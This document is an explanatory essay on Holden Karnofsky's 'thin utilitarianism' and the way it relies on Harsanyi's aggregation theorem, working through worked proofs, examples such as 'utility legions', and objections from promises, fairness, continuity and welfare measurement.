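# Holden Karnofsky's thin utilitarianism and Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

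## What is thin utilitarianism, and which decisions is it meant to guide?

Utilitarianism is a family of ethical theories in which the best action is the one that produces the most total good for everyone it affects. Thin utilitarianism is a simplified version that Holden Karnofsky, then co-CEO of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described in early 2022. It keeps two utilitarian ideas, that benefits and harms need consistent weights and that enough small benefits can outweigh any harm. It leaves out much else, including any full account of what makes a life go well. Karnofsky proposed it for a limited set of decisions, chiefly where to donate and which career to follow, and he had strong reservations about using it even for those.

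Before Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities that help a lot of people per dollar. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk among other causes, was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to its newsletter (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Karnofsky now works at the AI company Anthropic, mainly on its policy for managing the risks of its own models, according to *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

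Karnofsky's *Future-proof ethics* (2022) opened the series on ethics on his blog, Cold Takes, on 2 February 2022. The same day, he posted a longer, more technical companion essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a community that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time. *Defending One-Dimensional Ethics*, which followed on 15 February, discussed the strangest feature of the approach, which is that the chance to help a very large number of people in the same way can take over a person's ethical decisions. In the Forum version of *Future-proof ethics*, he wrote that about half of his purpose was to show outsiders why effective altruists hold such odd-looking views, and the other half was to show effective altruists the limits of those views.

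### The aim, and whether moral progress exists

In *Future-proof ethics*, Karnofsky starts from the bad record of common-sense morality. He quotes the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on practices that whole societies once accepted, including wife-beating, plantation slavery and lynching. Most people who took part were following a sense of right and wrong that they had absorbed from the people around them. People today have different intuitions but acquire them the same way, so Karnofsky sees the same risk. Intuitions are biased toward what is convenient to believe and what one's community finds respectable. People also mistake disgust at those who are different for a moral judgment, and they judge complicated matters badly, for instance when they assess an economic policy by picturing one person it would hurt.

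Karnofsky calls the alternative future-proof ethics. The aim is to make decisions that will still look right after much further moral reflection, whether one's own or society's.

Many readers objected that later morality may be different without being better. A medieval Christian would call today's acceptance of homosexuality decline, while people now call it progress. But people now are judging the past by their own standards, and their descendants will do the same to them. If morality changes without improving, it is unclear why anyone should care how it changes next.

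In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Karnofsky replied that by moral progress he meant changes the reader would regard as improvements, either because they come closer to an objective truth or because they result from better knowledge and reasoning, not whatever changes happen to come. He calls himself a "moral quasi-realist". He does not think morality is objective, but he cares what a later version of himself, who had learned and reflected more, would think of his present choices. He compares this to taste in art, which he considers subjective but still possible to cultivate. He admits that he has no further argument for a reader who sincerely regards the acceptance of homosexuality as a random change.

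The reply removes some of the circularity. A student can trust that another year of algebra will improve her answers without knowing which ones will change, and a person can trust learning and reflection in the same way. But the student can check her work against proofs. Some moral changes have a similar outside check. For example, people stopped hunting witches partly because they learned that witches don't exist. But when people change their views about whose suffering counts, the judgment that they reflected well is itself a moral judgment.

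In *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karnofsky conceded that he had communicated this badly. Patel suggested that "future Holden-proof ethics" would be a better label, and Karnofsky allowed that it might be. He had never meant that progress is inevitable. He expected, without much confidence, that effort would improve his own views slightly, and he did not assume that society's views would improve. His modest aim is to think now in a way that makes him less likely to be horrified later. That is a reason to examine one's morals, but it does not favor utilitarianism over any other theory. A devout Catholic could adopt the same aim and expect reflection to bring her closer to the Church's teaching.

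### The three pillars

Karnofsky rests his candidate for a future-proof ethics on three pillars: systemization, sentientism and thin utilitarianism.

Systemization means choosing a small set of principles that one deeply believes and deriving everything else from them, instead of judging each case by feel. A few principles can be scrutinized far more closely than thousands of separate reactions. Karnofsky compares this approach to physics. Most people can guess how a vase will fall off a desk, but the law of gravitation predicts much better in situations nobody has seen before. He also compares it to written law, whose fixed rules leave less room for a judge's moods and interests.

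Systemization still depends on intuitions, but on fewer of them, so a mistake in a founding principle spreads to every conclusion drawn from it, whereas mistakes in case-by-case morality tend to affect only one case. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel suggested to Karnofsky that the search for basic principles may be doomed if people's moral intuitions are complex and contradict one another. Karnofsky said that the contradictions do "somewhat suggest that". He still had sympathy for the project, because some intuitions come from a wish to treat others fairly and some from a wish to favor people who look like oneself, and people might be able to tell them apart with more thought.

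Sentientism holds that anyone who can feel pleasure and suffering counts as a person for ethical purposes. Karnofsky applies this to farm animals and, in principle, to some AI systems. The historical argument for it is that much past progress consisted of extending ethical concern to those who had been excluded. Karnofsky borrows the philosopher Peter Singer's example of a Greek tombstone from the fifth century BC, which records that the dead man killed seven men in war and then praises him for having brought sorrow to no one. The enemy dead, who came from other Greek cities, evidently did not count. Sentientism would decide such cases solely by the capacity for pleasure and suffering. Even so, Karnofsky told Patel that sentientism might be the weakest part of the overall view, because counting everyone in proportion to that capacity creates strange dilemmas that other views avoid.

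He also appeals to utilitarians' track record. Jeremy Bentham, a sentientist and a founder of utilitarianism who died in 1832, called for the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women and an end to laws against homosexual acts. Karnofsky treats this as only suggestive, since early utilitarians could have been ahead of their time for reasons unrelated to their theory. James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian judge and also a utilitarian, is an awkward case because he wrote a book attacking John Stuart Mill's defense of liberty and of equality for women.

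### Two statements of thin utilitarianism

The third pillar starts from what Karnofsky calls other-centered ethics, which is based as much as possible on the needs and wants of others rather than on one's own preferences and goals. He thinks anyone determined to have such an ethics will find it hard to avoid some form of utilitarianism. His argument relies on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955.

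The theorem uses three ideas: utility, expected utility theory and the Pareto principle. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for one person, on a scale where a gamble's utility is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. Suppose Ana can stay at home, see a film, or queue for returned concert tickets, with a 70% chance of getting in and an evening at home otherwise. Staying at home has a utility of 0 and the concert 10. If the film is as good for her as a 60% chance of the concert and a 40% chance of staying at home, its utility is 6. Queueing has a utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which makes it her best option. According to expected utility theory, averages of this kind can represent any consistent ranking of gambles. Under the Pareto principle, an option that is better for someone and worse for no one is better overall. If Ana's flatmate Ben is equally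 well off whatever she does, queueing is better overall than the film, even though she may end up at home.

In the blog post, Karnofsky defines thin utilitarianism by two commitments. The first is to consistent ethical weights. Saving one child from drowning and helping another get an education, for example, must be comparable, though many people would say they aren't. One must be worth a definite multiple of the other, perhaps twice or a hundred times as much, and that multiple must stay the same from one decision to the next. The second commitment is that enough minor benefits can outweigh any harm. If sparing someone a dust speck in the eye is worth a billionth as much as saving a life, then sparing two billion people a speck is worth more than saving one life.

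Karnofsky presents the second commitment as a consequence of the first, but the inference requires two assumptions. One is that the multiple is finite, so a life cannot be infinitely more valuable than relief from a speck. The other is that the billionth speck matters as much as the first. Someone could compare benefits consistently and still hold that each counts for less as their number grows. Harsanyi's theorem is supposed to rule out that view.

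The companion essay has a fuller statement, in four parts. A person who holds the view:

1. has no complete theory of who counts, but believes that the global poor, animals on factory farms and potential lives in the long-run future all matter;
2. has no complete theory of welfare, but believes that preventing malaria, improving farm conditions and preventing extinction are real benefits to those groups;
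3. does not treat expected utility theory or the Pareto principle as a rule for every decision, but uses both for optional acts such as charitable giving, so as to weigh others' interests consistently and never choose against the clear interests of everyone involved;
4. accepts that enough such benefits could have arbitrarily large value and could dominate a decision about where to donate.

On the fourth part, Karnofsky argues that a donor who cares less about the millionth case of malaria than about the first is following their own preference, since the millionth patient gains just as much from staying well.

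These statements share a name but differ in scope and content. The blog definition is purely formal. A person could accept it and give chickens no weight, because the question of who counts belongs to sentientism, a separate pillar. The companion essay's version applies only in some contexts, but it has much more content. It names three groups and asserts that each can benefit. Its boldest claim is that preventing extinction benefits potential people who would otherwise never live, and many people who accept the blog definition will not accept this. The meaning of "ethical weight" also differs slightly. In the blog post it is a ratio between two benefits, whereas in the companion essay it is a multiplier on one person's utility, which is the sense that matters for the theorem.

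Karnofsky leaves two familiar utilitarian ideas out of thin utilitarianism. One is the attitude that the ends justify the means. The other is hedonism, the theory that helping someone comes down to improving their balance of good over bad experiences. Sentientism, the view that only beings who feel pleasure and suffering matter, does not require hedonism, because someone can accept sentientism and still think that what is good for those beings is getting what they want. Karnofsky leans toward a theory of this kind, on which a person's good is what they would prefer if they were well informed.

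### Why the view stops at optional decisions

Karnofsky follows some personal rules that are not utilitarian, such as not deceiving people and keeping his word, and he wants to apply utilitarianism only where it does not conflict with them. In the companion essay, he sketches how this division might work and says he has a lot of sympathy with it, "though not total sympathy".

Karnofsky would let utilitarianism decide when hardly any moral consideration remains except how much good each option would do. He often finds this in large-scale philanthropy, so long as the giving is legal and involves no coercion or deception, because there are few norms about where a donor should give. He extends this to other acts that philosophers call supererogatory, meaning good to do but not required, including where to volunteer and which career to follow. In the blog post, he adds that rival theories deal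 largely with duties and rules, and offer little guidance to someone choosing among a huge number of worthy causes. By contrast, a person keeps promises without calculating the consequences, and might keep one even when certain that it fails an expected-utility test. Government policy should meet standards such as fairness and predictability, because society works better when it does.

Because the view covers only optional generosity, it avoids the best-known objections to utilitarianism, in which a surgeon kills one patient to save five or an official frames an innocent man to stop a riot. Karnofsky's reason for this limit is less secure. He points out that few rules govern donations, but that only leaves room for utilitarianism and doesn't show that it is the right guide. A donor might give to the hospital that saved her mother, out of gratitude, or to people whom her family's business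 once harmed. Karnofsky would answer that such gifts are about the donor's own debts and self-image, which other-centered ethics sets aside. This answer will persuade only someone who already wants an other-centered ethics. A donor who thinks gratitude is itself a moral reason can consistently reject the view.

Karnofsky's approach to giving also draws more on ordinary morality than the sketch allows for. When Patel brought up Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, which some critics thought had done harm, Karnofsky defended the grant, but not on expected value alone. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that there is something "irresponsible and uncooperative" about entering a field on a mistaken theory that a little more homework would have exposed. When moral outlooks conflict, he likes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "moral parliament" and pictures several people who disagree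 but get along and try to strike a deal. In practice he looks for actions that are very good on one view and not too bad on the others.

The view guides some of Karnofsky's decisions, but he writes in the blog post that he does not "unreservedly endorse" it. Although he states the four commitments in the first person, he explains in a footnote that the passage does not describe his personal views. It describes a position that has "significant pull" for him but about which he also has significant reservations. He told Patel that he had set the view out partly to argue against it later, and that he had not yet done so.

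## How does Harsanyi's theorem get from concern for others to adding up benefits?

Utilitarians add up benefits across people, but for a long time they gave no clear reason for adding. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took adding for granted. Concern for others does not obviously require adding, since a person could care about everyone and still put the worst-off first, or try to give everybody a fair share. Harsanyi (1955) gave the argument for adding in Part III of *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, where he proved that anyone who accepts a few premises about risk and unanimity has to rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

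### The four assumptions

Karnofsky presents the premises as four assumptions:

1. There is a particular set of persons who count, and the goal of ethics is to benefit them.
2. For each of these persons, some states of the world are better than others, by whatever standard.
3. Expected utility theory applies both to what is better for each person and to what is better overall.
4. The overall ranking satisfies the Pareto principle, for gambles as well as for certain outcomes.

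The third assumption lets us compare any two benefits numerically. Suppose a nice meal is exactly as good for someone as a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a long-lost relative. Then finding the relative is 1,000 times as good for them as the meal. Applying the same method to the overall ranking gives a ratio between a benefit to one person and a benefit to another. Karnofsky finds the second and third assumptions the hardest to believe at first, but they are also the ones he is most inclined to keep. His doubts are mainly about who counts and about the Pareto principle.

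### What the theorem establishes

Take a fixed set of N people. Write u1 for the first person's utility and w1 for their ethical weight, and so on up to person N. Given the four assumptions, the overall value of an outcome is

V = w1·u1 + w2·u2 + … + wN·uN + a constant

and the value of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of V over its outcomes. The constant raises or lowers every option's score by the same amount, so it never affects the ranking.

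Harsanyi's original proof used a weaker Pareto condition, under which two options are equally good overall if they are equally good for everyone. This is enough to derive a weighted sum, but some weights could be zero or negative. For example, an observer who wanted to minimize total utility would satisfy the condition. Karnofsky's version of the principle makes every weight positive. Pivato sets out this result in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, a summary of work by the economist John Weymark.

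The theorem does not specify the size of the weights. Someone could weight their own family a million times more heavily than strangers without contradicting it, though this would hardly be an other-centered ethics. For any single choice, some set of weights will favor an option as long as it is better for at least one person. The theorem is more restrictive over many choices, because the same weights must apply to all of them.

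### The proof, with Alice and Bob

Karnofsky's informal proof involves two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has ten apples and Bob has ten pears. Karnofsky asks whether an action is good if it would give Alice ten bananas and Bob ten oranges instead.

The proof begins by measuring what the change is worth to Alice and to Bob, using assumptions 2 and 3. The unit is the benefit of one extra lemon. Suppose a one-in-three chance of getting the bananas, and otherwise keeping her apples, is exactly as good for Alice as keeping her apples and getting a lemon. Then the change is worth 3 units to her. Suppose a coin toss that gives Bob either the oranges or his pears plus a lemon is exactly as good for him as keeping his pears. Then the change is worth −1 unit to him.

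Next, each person gets an ethical weight, and Alice's is 1 by definition. If giving Bob a lemon is twice as good overall as giving Alice one, Bob's weight is 2. None of the assumptions determines Bob's weight, but assumption 3 implies that he has one.

In a world where Alice gets the bananas and Bob keeps his pears, Bob is as well off as before, so by the Pareto principle the overall ranking has to agree with Alice's, and this world is worth 3 units more than the present one. By the same reasoning, a world in which only Bob's fruit changes is worth −1 × 2 = −2.

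The last step compares two coin tosses.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Split toss | Alice gets bananas, Bob keeps pears | Alice keeps apples, Bob gets oranges |
| Joint toss | Alice gets bananas, Bob gets oranges | Alice keeps apples, Bob keeps pears |

Alice has a 50% chance of bananas in both tosses, and Bob has a 50% chance of oranges in both. Neither has any reason to prefer one toss to the other, so by the Pareto principle the two are equally good overall. (The principle is stated only in terms of "better", but if one toss were worse overall, a slight improvement could make it better for someone and still leave it ranked lower, which the principle rules out.) By expected utility theory, the split toss is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × (−2) = ½. The joint toss is worth half the value of the full change, because tails leaves everything as it is. The full change is therefore worth 3 − 2 = 1, and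 the action is good. If Bob's weight were 4, the full change would be worth 3 − 4 = −1, and the action would be bad.

Suppose someone doesn't add the benefits, and values the full change at only ½ because it would leave Alice and Bob unequal. The joint toss is then worth ¼ and the split toss ½, so this person prefers the split toss, although it is no better for Alice or for Bob. Now suppose the joint toss also gives Alice a grape. If the grape is a small enough benefit, this person still prefers the split toss, which violates the Pareto principle because the joint toss is now better for Alice and no worse for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, who use almost the same gamble, trace the adding to the laws of probability. An expected value is already a sum, and the Pareto principle extends that sum from changes that affect people one at a time to changes that affect them together. The same argument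 works for N people, with a 1-in-N draw instead of a coin toss.

The proof assumes there are worlds in which only one person's situation changes. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2008), d'Aspremont and Mongin call this condition "independent prospects" and say Harsanyi used it without stating it. The condition would fail if Alice and Bob were a couple whose fortunes always rose and fell together by the same amount, because no option would affect only one of them. Weights of 1 for her and 2 for him would then rank the options the same way as 2 for her and 1 for him. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk see no harm in assuming the condition, since an ethical theory can consider situations that are merely logically possible.

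The weighted sum does not depend on it in any case. *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) proves the theorem without it for a finite number of people and outcomes. The idea is that overall value can depend only on individual utilities. Suppose it also depended on whether people keep their promises, apart from any effect on anyone's utility. Then one could shift the probabilities so that people became more likely to keep promises while everyone's expected utility stayed the same. The shift would count as an improvement even though it was no better for anyone, which the Pareto principle forbids.

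### From a day at the beach to a death

Karnofsky uses the same premises to argue that enough small pleasures can outweigh a death. In *Defending One-Dimensional Ethics*, he stages a debate between utilitarian and non-utilitarian versions of himself. The utilitarian describes four buttons, only one of which you can press.

| Button | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Person 1 gets a nice day at the beach |
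| 1A | There is a 1-in-100-million chance that 100 million people like Person 1 each get a nice day at the beach |
| 2 | Person 2 gets a few hours at the beach |
| 3 | Person 2 escapes a 1-in-100-million risk of dying in the prime of life |

Button 1 is better than Button 2, because a whole day is a bigger benefit than a few hours. This step compares two people, so it depends on how they are weighted, and it holds only if Person 1 doesn't count for much less than Person 2.

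Button 2 is better than Button 3. Driving a few miles carries a risk of death greater than 1 in 100 million, and people happily drive farther than that to reach a beach. The non-utilitarian wonders whether these people are irrational to do so. The utilitarian replies that anyone who refused such risks would almost never leave the house. If the beach is better for Person 2, as assumptions 2 and 3 imply, and Person 1 is unaffected, then Button 2 is better overall by the Pareto principle.

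Button 1A is as good as Button 1. Suppose Button 1 gave the beach day to a random member of the 100 million instead of to Person 1. If all of them have the same weight and would enjoy the day equally, it makes no difference overall who gets it, so by expected utility theory the random draw is as good as the original button. The random draw gives each person a 1-in-100-million chance of a beach day, the same as Button 1A does, so by the Pareto principle the random draw and Button 1A are equally good.

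Under expected utility theory, rankings are transitive, so Button 1A is better than Button 3. A 1-in-100-million chance of 100 million beach days is therefore worth more than removing a 1-in-100-million risk of one death. Karnofsky then cancels the equal probabilities and concludes that 100 million beach days are worth more than preventing one death.

The cancellation relies on expected utility theory for the overall ranking. In that theory, a small chance of an outcome is worth its probability times its value, so whatever is better at a probability of one in 100 million is also better when certain. (Strictly, one must first make the beach days and the death depend on the same random draw, so that both happen or neither does. By the Pareto principle, this makes no difference overall, because every individual's chances stay the same.) Many people accept tiny risks of death for trivial benefits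 but would never trade a certain death for any number of trivial benefits. They can agree with each step before the cancellation. To reject the cancellation, they have to let the comparison depend on how likely the outcomes are, and so give up expected utility theory for moral rankings.

### Can a large enough group outweigh anything?

Karnofsky extends the argument to any harm, however horrible. When his non-utilitarian side brings up being tortured to death, his utilitarian side replies that people could do more to avoid being kidnapped and tortured, but don't bother. He concludes that there is always some risk of the harm small enough to accept for a modest benefit, and some number of such benefits that outweighs the harm. He calls a group large enough for its combined benefits to do so a "utility legion", after the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a single being that gains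 so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to it.

Karnofsky's mathematical reason is that raising only one person's utility, or only the number of people who get some benefit, can make the weighted sum as large as one likes. The philosopher Jacob Nebel correctly commented that this requires assumptions beyond Harsanyi's premises, such as that utilities have no upper bound. If nobody's utility can exceed 100, a person with a weight of 1 can never add more than 100 to the total, so no utility monster can exceed that limit.

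The claim about legions doesn't require anyone to have an enormous utility, but it does require enough people, and weights that do not shrink as their numbers grow. The theorem provides neither, because it covers a fixed, finite population and does not connect the weights in one population with the weights in a larger one. Suppose Bob has a weight of 1 and stands to lose 3 units, while each member of a group stands to gain 1 unit. If the members' weights are 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, their combined weighted gain stays below 2 however many they are, so Bob's loss always outweighs it. If each member has a weight of 1, four members' gains outweigh his loss. Both sets of weights are consistent with all four assumptions.

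Karnofsky would object to the shrinking weights for the same reason he objects to caring less about the millionth malaria patient than about the first. He also argues that once people agree that someone matters at all, there are limits to how low they can set that person's weight. That is a reasonable judgment about fairness, but one has to add it to the theorem. With equal weights, it does follow more modestly that the same benefit to a million people is worth exactly a million times as much as it is to one. Whether this outweighs a particular harm depends on the numbers. If people would accept only a 1-in-100-quintillion risk of some horror in return for a day at the beach, the argument could require 100 quintillion beachgoers, more than ten billion times the number of people alive.

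### The legions in practice

Karnofsky thinks utility legions are behind most of the real disputes between effective altruists and their critics. One example is the global poor, hundreds of millions of whom could each benefit from a $5 bednet. He finds the same structure in a well-known argument about a child drowning in a pond. Readers agree that they would give up thousands of dollars to save the child, which amounts to giving the child a high weight, and then learn that charities can save a great many such children.

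Farmed animals are even more numerous, with billions on factory farms in the United States alone. If someone counts a chicken's interests at 1% of a human's, but the same money helps more than 100 times as many chickens as humans, they must either lower that weight or put chickens first. There are about ten quintillion insects, so some people argue that even a one-in-a-million chance that insects matter could make their interests dominate. Future people could also form a legion if we count people who may never exist.

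Helping such groups feels unlike ordinary morality, partly because they rarely respond, whereas a neighbor can return a favor or say that it didn't help. Karnofsky is especially uncomfortable with the lack of reciprocity, and compares the resulting ethics to a scoreboard disconnected from the rest of life.

The same reasoning can lead a donor to put everything into one program. Karnofsky imagines having $1 billion to spend on either bednets or schools. Bednets avert one child's death from malaria for every $2,000. Improving schools in disadvantaged parts of the United States costs $15,000 per student and benefits each about as much as finishing high school instead of dropping out, including roughly $10,000 a year in extra earnings. The full sum would avert 500,000 deaths or help about 67,000 students. Most people would rather avoid a 10% chance of premature death than get a 10% chance of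 the better education, so bednets provide a bigger benefit to more people. If averting each death continues to cost $2,000, the whole $1 billion should go to bednets. Karnofsky compares only programs that help humans in the near term and ignores their indirect effects. He calls the conclusion plausible, though probably not strictly true.

Karnofsky's non-utilitarian side objects that nobody puts all their savings into one stock or spends all their money on bananas. But the hundredth banana of the week is worth less than the first, whereas in this example saving the last child costs no more than saving the first and helps the child just as much. Karnofsky agrees that the world's giving as a whole should be diversified, but if the world spends $10 billion too little on global health, a single donor can put $1 billion there without overshooting. In practice, a program would probably reach the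 easiest places first, and its costs would then rise. By the same reasoning, the donor should switch once something else does more good per dollar.

The non-utilitarian also fears that the whole gift might help nobody. Karnofsky answers that this risk should worry the donor more than the recipients. Suppose one plan is certain to help 500,000 out of a million people, chosen at random, and another has a 50% chance of helping all million. Each person has a 50% chance of help under either plan, so by the Pareto principle the plans are equally good, just as the two coin tosses were for Alice and Bob. A donor who still prefers the first plan because it is certain to help someone has to reject the Pareto principle for gambles.

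## Which premises of the theorem can be rejected, and at what cost?

The proof is valid, so anyone who doesn't want to add up benefits has to reject at least one of the four assumptions. A critic can also accept the weighted sum but deny that it measures welfare, or deny that there is a fair way to set the weights.

### Promises and the Pareto principle

Karnofsky tests the Pareto principle with a case in which Person A must decide whether to keep a solemn promise to Person B. In a separate case, A and B find an object that only one of them can have and that is more useful to A.

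| Outcome | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: A breaks the promise | 50 | 10 |
| 1b: A keeps the promise | 10 | 20 |
| 2a: A gets the object | 49.9 | 10 |
| 2b: B gets the object | 10.1 | 20 |

Someone who would let A have the object ranks 2a above 2b. By the Pareto principle, 1a is better than 2a, because A has slightly more and B has the same. For the same reason, 2b is better than 1b. So 1a is better than 1b, and A should break the promise.

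Defenders of the principle usually reply that broken promises do further damage, for example to trust. That is true of real promises, but the numbers in the example already include any such damage. Karnofsky is far more confident that breaking a promise is wrong, other things equal, than that it tends to make people worse off.

A better reply is that the theorem ranks states of the world, and what a person may do is a separate question. Then 1a could be the better outcome even though A has a duty to choose 1b. This reply keeps all four assumptions, but the theorem no longer settles how anyone should act. Karnofsky doesn't find the distinction helpful, because he often can't tell whether an intuition is about which state is better or about what a person may do.

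*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a ranking that violates the Pareto principle only slightly is still close to a weighted sum, so rejecting the principle makes a large difference only if the departure from it is large. In the promise example, with equal weights, breaking the promise (1a) gives a total of 60 and keeping it (1b) gives 30, so someone who prefers 1b must count the broken promise itself as a loss of more than 30. They would then rank 1a below an outcome with no promise in which A has 25 and B has 6, although both are worse off in that outcome.

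One commenter on Karnofsky's essay objected that concern for others does not lead to these assumptions. Kant's ethics includes duties toward other people, and even duties to oneself, such as developing one's talents, can be justified as ways of becoming useful to others. The objection has merit, because if A keeps the promise because B is entitled to rely on it, A is thinking about B, though not only about B's welfare. Karnofsky's other-centered ethics therefore needs a further premise, that all we owe others is to benefit them.

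Karnofsky's restriction to optional decisions helps in some cases. If a donor owes nothing to either of two charities, none of the outcomes being compared includes a broken promise, so the proof works for them. But giving can create obligations. Suppose a foundation promises a clinic three years of funding, and a year later finds a charity that would do twice as much good with the money. As in the earlier promise example, the restriction only leaves the decision to ordinary morality. It also doesn't help with fairness, since a donor who owes nobody anything still has to choose among recipients.

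### Equal chances and equal outcomes

The economist Peter Diamond raised a fairness objection in 1967. Suppose Alice and Bob would gain equally from a benefit that only one of them can have. If the two outcomes are equally good, expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin is just as good as giving Alice the benefit. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Bob a chance.

Other critics care instead about how equal people end up. A third option, in which a coin decides whether both people benefit or neither does, distinguishes the two concerns because it guarantees an equal outcome.

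| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Choose Alice | Alice 1, Bob 0 | Alice 1, Bob 0 |
| Toss for who benefits | Alice 1, Bob 0 | Alice 0, Bob 1 |
| Toss for whether both benefit | Alice 1, Bob 1 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |

With equal weights, each option has an expected total of 1, so the theorem implies that they are equally good. Someone who values equal chances would rather toss a coin for who benefits than choose Alice. This preference is compatible with the Pareto principle, since the toss is better for Bob and worse for Alice. But as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, it violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which adding the same chance of some third prospect to two options never changes which is better. Someone who values equal outcomes prefers the toss that benefits both or neither to the toss for who benefits. This violates the Pareto principle for gambles,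 because each person has a 50% chance of benefiting under either toss.

Karnofsky gives an example that raises both concerns. Four people care only about their own money and value every dollar equally. They could get $2,000 each, or the fourth could get $6,000 and the others $1,000 each. The equal split looks fairer. But if a random draw decided who got the $6,000, each person's expected amount would be ¾ × $1,000 + ¼ × $6,000 = $2,250. All four would therefore prefer the draw to the equal split, so by the Pareto principle the draw is better. If the four count equally, it makes no difference who gets the $6,000, so by expected utility theory giving it to the fourth person outright is as good as the draw, and therefore better than the equal split.

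Diamond could accept the draw and still object to just picking the fourth person. A defender of equal outcomes has to refuse the draw even though all four people want it, which is hard to reconcile with an ethics based on what others want. One argument for refusing comes from the economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, who hold that one should decide as one would with full information. We already know that, compared with the equal split, the draw will leave one person $4,000 better off and three people $1,000 worse off. If we would choose the equal split on learning the winner's name, whoever it was, it is odd to choose the draw just because we don't know the name yet. A utilitarian would agree that the name shouldn't matter, but would choose the unequal outcome whether or not the name was known.

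The example also relies on people valuing every dollar equally, but an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has a lot. Suppose each doubling of a person's money benefits them equally. Going from $1,000 to $16,000 takes four doublings, so a one-in-four chance of it is worth one doubling, the same as a certain $2,000. Nobody would then accept the draw for a prize below $16,000, and the theorem would favor the equal split over the draw for $6,000. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an essay on combining people's values to guide a future AI, makes the general point that intuitions about how to distribute good things may not apply to utility.

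Utility can also include fairness. If it is bad for Bob to be passed over without a chance, then losing a toss is better for him than never having had one, and the theorem supports the toss. This is plausible if Bob would resent being passed over, but less so if he never finds out. If we count every moral concern as part of someone's utility, the assumptions will fit every moral view, so the theorem will rule nothing out.

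### Rejecting expected utility

Besides independence, expected utility theory assumes completeness (any two options are comparable), transitivity and continuity. Suppose a day at the beach is better than a day at home, which is better than dying. Continuity then implies that the beach is still better than home if going there adds a small enough risk of death. Karnofsky's argument that enough beach days outweigh a death depends on this.

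Without continuity, some harms can take absolute priority. For example, we could score each outcome with two numbers, one for deaths and one for everything else, and add up each across people. If we compare outcomes by deaths first and use the second number only to break ties, no number of beach days can make up for one extra death. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas generalize Harsanyi's result in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019), so we still add across people after dropping both axioms, though the things we add need not be ordinary numbers.

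The drawback appears when a choice affects only one person. By the Pareto principle, the overall ranking must then match what is better for that person. If avoiding death always comes first overall, it must also come first within each person's life, so nobody should ever accept the small risk of death in driving to the beach.

Someone could instead accept continuity for each person and reject it only for the overall ranking. But the Pareto principle then allows absolute priority only between individuals, not between kinds of harm. For example, one could rank outcomes by total human welfare and consider chickens only to break ties. This is consistent and stops chickens from dominating, but it means that the slightest convenience for one human outweighs any amount of suffering among farmed chickens.

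Karnofsky grants that expected utility theory describes people's behavior poorly. He defends it as a standard for ethics because someone who violates it may accept a series of bets that is guaranteed to leave them worse off. A commenter replied that expected utility maximizers can face the same problem if utility has no upper limit and there are infinitely many possible outcomes.

Suppose a ticket pays 2 units of utility with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite, although every prize is finite. You learn that your ticket has won 1,024 units, and someone offers to swap it for a new ticket whose prizes are each 1 unit smaller. The new ticket still has infinite expected utility, so you accept, as you would have whatever you had won. Even before you learn your prize, you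 can therefore predict that you will end up with the new ticket, although the original was better.

This weakens the case for combining expected utility theory with unlimited utilities, but it doesn't affect the theorem when there are finitely many outcomes or utilities have an upper limit. You could avoid the loss by resolving in advance to keep the first ticket. But, as the commenter pointed out, people who violate the axioms could use similar resolutions to avoid other losing bets, so the threat of such bets gives them less reason to accept the axioms.

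Some arguments for utilitarian conclusions use no premises about risk. Gustafsson's *Utilitarianism without Moral Aggregation* builds on one of these, the Argument for Best Outcomes. If Alice and Bob count equally, saving Bob is as good as saving Alice. Saving Bob and Carol is better than saving Bob alone, because it is better for Carol and worse for no one. So saving Bob and Carol is better than saving Alice, and this follows without comparing one group's total welfare with another's. Gustafsson extends this reasoning to utilitarian evaluations in general. A critic who rejects only expected utility theory still has to answer this argument.

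### Is the sum a sum of welfare?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorem does not establish utilitarianism even if its premises are true. The theorem's utilities are numbers that represent how good gambles are for people, and the proof does not show that these numbers are proportional to welfare.

Suppose utility is the square root of welfare. In one outcome, two people have welfare levels of 4 and 0. In another, both have 1. The utilities add up to √4 + √0 = 2 in the first and √1 + √1 = 2 in the second, so the theorem ranks the outcomes equally. But total welfare is 4 in the first and 2 in the second, so a utilitarian would prefer the first. Adding up square roots is a form of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off.

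The same square root can represent caution about risk. A gamble with equal chances of welfare 4 and welfare 0 has an expected utility of ½ × √4 = 1, so it is only as good as a certain welfare of 1, although its expected welfare is 2. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the theorem links the right attitude to inequality with the right attitude to risk. Utilitarianism follows only if one adds Bernoulli's hypothesis, that a gamble is exactly as good for someone as getting its expected welfare for certain. This is hard to believe at first, because it implies that staking all one's welfare on a fair double-or-nothing bet is no worse for a person than keeping it.

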